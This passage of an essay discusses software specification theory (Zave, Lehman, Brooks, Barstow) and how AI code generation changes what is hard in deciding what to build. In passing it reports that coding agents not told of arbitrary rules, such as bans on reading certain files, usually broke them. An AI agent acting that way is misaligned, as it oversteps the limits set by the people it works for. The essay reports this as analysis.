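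This account fits the neutron beam case very well. The researchers could prove that the software started the shut-off, but needed evidence about wires, relays and the network to conclude that the beam would stop. It also explains why a DNA synthesiser that makes only signed sequences could still make a dangerous one.

This explanation fits code quality badly. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches that worked but were badly written. A messy patch can behave exactly like a tidy one, so a description of the program's behaviour would fit both. One could count the maintainers as part of the environment, but the specification would then have to describe the code as well as its behaviour.

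Meir Lehman (not the Lehman who wrote about GenProg) was interested in programs that change their surroundings, unlike the turnstile, which leaves the zoo much the same. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog post about Lehman's 1980 paper of the same name, describes three types of program. An S-program solves a problem that a specification fully defines. A P-program solves a real-world problem approximately. An E-program automates a human activity and becomes part of the world it models. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) notes that the problem behind a P-program can still be precise. The rules of chess are precise, for example, but no computer can try every possible game to find the best move.

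Chrome is a good example of an E-program. Page authors test in Chrome, some pages come to depend on its quirks, and other browsers have to copy them, so Chrome has changed what it means to display the web correctly. Lehman wrote that an E-program can be "formally correct but useless", or break its specification and still satisfy its users. Rašić would presumably agree, being happy with SWB and not caring about its scores on standards tests.

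Lehman's account doesn't explain the PDF image with two widths. That gap existed because nobody had chosen a rule, not because the world had changed. It also isn't always clear which type a program belongs to. C's sorting function looks like an S-program, but other programs came to depend on a property outside its specification.

Lehman also claimed that developers can always divide a P-program or E-program until every module is an S-program. The neutron project partly supports this, since its control software had a precise specification and a proof. But the researchers' first model of the whole machine failed its check, and Terzian complained mainly about how FastRender's parts fitted together. Dividing a program makes its parts easier to specify, but somebody still has to show that the whole program does what people want.

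### Long specifications and unstated knowledge

Critics of formal verification argued in the 1970s that real specifications have little in common with the specification of sorting. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They wrote that such specifications are often about as long as the programs and can change daily or even hourly. They also cited an estimate that over half the code in real systems handles user interfaces and error messages, which they considered impossible to verify.

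This fits a web browser, whose standards change continuously and have millions of subtests, better than it fits a compiler, since CompCert's definition of C is only a small part of the development. The critics also thought that nobody would verify a large practical system, partly because no one would want to read the proofs. They were wrong about this, since CompCert and seL4 have both been verified, and a proof assistant can check a proof that no human reads.

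Later cases give more support to another of their objections. They argued that proving a program matches its specification is valuable only if the two have independent origins. In HACL* and in Claude's answers to CLEVER, programs matched flawed specifications, so the proofs succeeded. If an AI system writes both the specification and the program from the same misreading of a request, the proof will not reveal the mistake.

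A specification can also leave out things its authors know well. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can say. Similarly, Brooks (1986) wrote in *No Silver Bullet* that one obstacle to putting experts' knowledge into programs is finding experts who know why they do things and can explain it.

Barstow's 1984 article *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* describes programs for oil exploration that work out what kind of rock and fluid surround a well from measurements taken inside it. In one problem, an analyst states seven equations with seven unknowns. A synthesis tool could solve them algebraically and turn the solution into code. But analysts know that two of the equations are rough approximations, so they would first use the reliable measurements to work out the composition of the rock, then analyse the fluids separately. A program that simply solved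 the seven equations would therefore give worse answers, even though it did exactly what the analyst had stated.

Barstow found a lot of this knowledge in existing programs. Only about a quarter of the code for the calculations dealt with the main equations. The rest handled special situations, such as a result in which water filled more than 100% of the available space. Barstow concluded that the difficulty came from knowledge of oil wells rather than from algorithm design, the focus of most research on automatic programming.

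Unstated knowledge also explains why checklists often failed for freelance design work. It doesn't explain the wrong rounding constant in libcrux, because the people involved could state the correct rule but somebody wrote down the wrong number.

Language models have learned many unstated conventions from human writing, though they often miss requirements that apply only in particular situations. People can also supply unstated knowledge when they see an example, which is why TiCoder's questions about inputs work. If nobody has made a decision yet, an example can't reveal it, but it can prompt someone to make it.

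Lawyers and economists study a related problem in contracts, which are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, some terms would cost too much to write down, and a court couldn't verify others. Berry (1997), in *Requirements Iceberg*, compares software requirements with contracts because both have to cover situations that nobody knows about yet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI.

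All three reasons appear in the cases. Nobody seems to have foreseen a PDF image with two widths. Writing a rule for every feature of a notes application would take a lot of work. And Microsoft couldn't reliably tell when Bing's users had completed a task. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A decorator hired to paint a room knows not to paint the windows, even if the contract doesn't mention them. Custom helps much less with arbitrary rules, such as a ban on reading certain files, and agents that weren't told about such rules usually broke them.

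But the gamer, the journalist and the accountant had none of these problems. Each knew exactly what they wanted, could write it down in three numbers, and could easily check the result. Yet whichever browser they chose, a majority would have preferred another. This differs from an incomplete contract, whose parties have at least agreed on something.

### Deciding what to build

Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. "No Silver Bullet" distinguishes the essential difficulties of working out what a program should be from accidental ones caused by tools, such as awkward programming languages and slow computers.

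Brooks went further and argued that clients can't completely specify a modern program before they have tried some versions of it. They usually don't know which questions they need to answer. Even "make it work like our old manual system" is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. This fits the Upwork jobs, where many requirements came up only well into the conversation. It also fits the notes application, since few people have a view on how to handle conflicting offline edits until they have lost an edit.

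In Ladybird's case, by contrast, web standards had already settled most of what the browser should do, and the hard part was implementing it all. Most of CompCert's development was proof. Writing the code or the proofs was a very large part of both projects, and this kind of work now takes much less effort with AI.

Brooks did not expect this. He doubted that AI would bring revolutionary gains in programming, and was sceptical about generating programs from stated problems except in a few cases, such as sorting and some differential equations, where tools could already do it. In such cases a few parameters describe the problem, programmers know many ways to solve it, and explicit rules determine which method to use. Brooks found it hard even to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software. Language models have since extended it to browsers and compilers, so he was wrong about how far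 the effort of "saying it" could fall. That doesn't refute his claim about deciding what to build, which is still a problem for anyone who wants a better browser.

If clients learn what they want by trying a program, the specification can't be finished before the programming starts. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argue that specification and implementation have to overlap. Siddiqi (1994), in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*, quotes their view that separating the two is "overly naive". Swartout and Balzer describe the specification as just the part of a design that people have already fixed, and the implementation as the part they still have to do.

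Siddiqi also quotes Alan Davis as saying that "one person's 'how' is another person's 'what'". For example, a payroll program's source code describes how an employer pays its staff, but it also specifies what the compiled program must do.

HTML5 fits Swartout and Balzer's view closely, because its standard, tests and parsers developed together. Implementing a goal can also mean giving up part of it, as when Carlini's agents had to fall back on GCC for Linux's boot code. But some specifications don't need revision during implementation. People knew long before lean-zip that decompressing a compressed file should return the original data, and writing the program gave no one a reason to change that requirement.

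### Waterfall development and one-shot generation

In waterfall development, a team completes the requirements, design, code and testing in order, without returning to earlier stages. Generating a program from a single prompt is similar, because the person has to state everything before seeing anything work. In a 1995 speech quoted in *Requirements Iceberg* (Berry, 2004), Brooks said the waterfall model is wrong. Coding agents also did very badly when they had to work from a client's first request alone.

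But waterfall development was so bad in large part because trying again took so long. Clients couldn't casually ask for another system when human programmers needed a year to write one. If a model can write a small program in minutes, the client can look at it, change the request and generate a new version, using the finished program as a prototype.

Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that programmers had produced good software whether they wrote a specification or built a prototype before the final program. They suggest that a second attempt helps perhaps because the programmers are thinking carefully about the problem for the second time, rather than because of the specification or prototype itself. If so, someone who generates ten versions without looking closely at any of them may gain very little.

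A person also has to notice what is wrong. *The Next Turn of the Spiral* gives the example of someone who asks a language model to "encrypt the user's password". The request doesn't specify an algorithm or how to manage the keys, so the model chooses both, leaving no visible gap. The user can log in whether or not these choices are secure. The request itself is probably a mistake, since websites should normally store a one-way hash of a password, which nobody can decrypt, but testing the login page repeatedly wouldn't reveal this either.

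Berry gives three reasons why requirements change, and iteration helps with some more than others. People keep adding features, which good project management can limit. They make mistakes, which prototypes can reveal. And using software changes what people need from it, as Lehman described, so some requirements will change however good the first version was.

Iteration works well when one person hasn't decided what they want, because each round settles some of it. For example, they see a version of the program, realise that it should keep both copies of a conflicting note, and ask for that.

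Faster code generation helps much less when people disagree. If the gamer, the journalist and the accountant voted on each new release, they could replace browser A with C, C with B, and B with A again. Each change would be an improvement for two of the three users, so the cycle could repeat forever, and generating code faster would only speed it up.

Iteration could still help this group if it produced a browser that all three preferred, or if seeing the alternatives changed somebody's mind. Siddiqi cites the computer scientist Joseph Goguen's view that requirements emerge from interactions between people rather than existing in advance, and suggests studying those interactions instead of collecting each user's needs separately. Browser vendors did agree on HTML parsing, but a common answer was worth more to them than getting their own way. The three users can install different browsers,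 but people who disagree about how much risk to accept from a DNA synthesiser can't each choose their own level, because an epidemic would affect all of them, and they can't safely learn from a bad first version.

### Costs that AI can lower, and decisions left to people

The difficulty of writing a long specification is mostly the effort it takes, and AI can reduce that effort. The same is true of stating unstated knowledge, to the extent that a model has learned the relevant conventions or can draw them out with good questions. AI also makes it easier to revise a specification after seeing the program, as Swartout and Balzer recommended. It can help find the domain knowledge that Jackson and Zave argue is needed, for example by searching accident reports for runways on which wheels skidded. And it can suggest situations that the parties to a contract didn't foresee, although nobody can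 be sure that it has found them all.

AI can also reduce the work of making the endless changes Lehman described, but the world will keep changing. Barstow considered the argument that a tool could rewrite the whole program whenever something changed, and replied that a tool that really understood the program should be able to modify it easily without starting again.

Kaindl and Ferdigg, in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, distinguish defining an AI system's goals from communicating them. AI has made goals much easier to communicate, since people can now state many of them in ordinary English. Defining them still involves choices that no amount of information can settle, such as how much privacy to give up for speed, whose preferences count, and what risk of an epidemic is acceptable.

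People can hand such choices to an AI system. Rašić let Claude make every technical decision, which worked because Rašić was the only user and was happy with the result. But if the three users asked Claude to pick a browser, two of them would still prefer a different one and would need some reason to accept Claude's choice.

Brooks also made an argument about what happens when only the accidental work gets cheaper. If a tool eliminates a fraction a of the work on a project and leaves the rest unchanged, the project gets faster by a factor of

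1 / (1 − a)

If programming and testing take 80% of the time and deciding what to build takes 20%, cutting all the programming and testing would make the project five times as fast. A tenfold gain requires cutting 90% of the work, and Brooks doubted that accidental work made up that much of the total.

The formula assumes that deciding takes as long as before, which is probably too pessimistic for a single client. Someone who can try three working versions of a notes application in an afternoon will usually decide faster than someone who has to imagine them. Groups may gain less. The PDF Association could have agents test every possible rule for abbreviated names on millions of files, but its members would still have to agree on which to adopt.
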